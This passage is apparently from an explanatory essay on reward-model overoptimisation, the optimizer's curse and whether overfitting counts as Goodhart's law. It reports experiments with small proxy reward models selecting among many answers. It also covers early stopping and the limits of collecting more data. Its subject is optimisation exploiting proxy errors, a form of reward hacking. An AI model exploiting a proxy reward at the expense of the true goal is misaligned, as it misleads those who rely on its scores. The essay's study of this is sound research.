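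In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards. Much smaller reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the peak gain closely followed a straight line in √(ln n), where n is the number of comparisons. That line explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √n. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln n) by just 40%, so adding comparisons soon yields little further gain.

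The exact form is less certain. For the smallest reward model, a line in ln n explained 99.0% of the variation, practically as much as one in √(ln n), and it fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. Larger reward models gave clearer support for the square root. Reaching the peak gain also requires knowing the true reward, to tell when to stop. The judge was again a model, so these experiments measure the harm from having few comparisons but not from asking people the wrong question.

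The close fit is somewhat surprising because, in the theory, comparing two answers gives no information about any others, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises to new answers.

### Is overfitting an example of Goodhart's law?

Gao and colleagues call overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. A more ambitious claim is that overfitting exemplifies a *strong version* of the law, in which optimising a proxy effectively makes results on the true goal worse in absolute terms, often much worse than with no optimisation.

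Simple examples show that random sampling alone can cause this. If last year's order was 0.25 units from the optimum, keeping it has a regret of 0.031. Switching to the batch solution from four days of accurate records raises the expected regret to 0.125, whereas moving only a fifth of the way there lowers it to 0.025. The linear regression with 90 parameters and 100 examples is a more extreme case. Its expected loss on new data is 11, while always predicting zero gives 2 if the squared true weights sum to 1.

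But a decline is not inevitable. With ten parameters instead of 90, the fitted model does much better than predicting zero. When Chen and colleagues made 20 passes over the same mathematics problems, the success rate on new problems levelled off instead of falling. The optimizer's curse explains why the winning score is too good, but it does not by itself imply that the solution gets worse. That depends on how the errors vary across solutions and where the optimiser started.

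Overfitting can fall under Goodhart's law without covering every case of it. Critics of the comparison object that overfitting leaves out causal failures and the law's standard examples, in which people deliberately undermine a measure. These omissions are a good reason not to treat overfitting and Goodhart's law as the same thing.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises the more serious difficulty that the regressional mechanism does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. In the benign case, the correlation collapses among the selected options while the goal keeps improving. This mild overfitting counts as a Goodhart effect if losing the correlation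 is enough, but not if the goal also has to get worse. The regression with 90 parameters counts on either reading.

### Lessons for other proxies

The winner's score is suspect under any proxy whose errors differ between options, whether or not those errors come from sampling. A school with unusually good exam results is more likely than others to have benefited from an error, such as an easy set of questions or a talent for coaching. Early stopping and penalties for moving far from a familiar solution also help with many proxies, because they limit how far the optimiser can exploit either kind of error, but they also prevent some real improvement. The stopping rule for reinforcement learning relies on the same trade-off.

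The advice to collect more data depends heavily on independent random sampling. So do the 1/n and 1/√n rates, the guarantee that value bias cannot grow with n, and the use of held-out examples, cross-validation or the Optimizer's Information Criterion to correct a score. All of these treat the batch as an unbiased sample of the true objective. If the proxy is misspecified, they describe how well the solution will do on the proxy in future, not on the true objective. Measuring that requires some observations that don't share the proxy's flaw, such as the owner's own count at closing time.

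New data can still help if it comes from the region the optimiser has reached, as fresh comparisons do for a reward model. Even then, people who benefit from a high score may adapt to each new measurement, whereas randomly drawn examples never do. If the owner of the bakeries surveys a thousand more customers, luck will affect the ratings less, but the managers' relatives can still respond to the survey.
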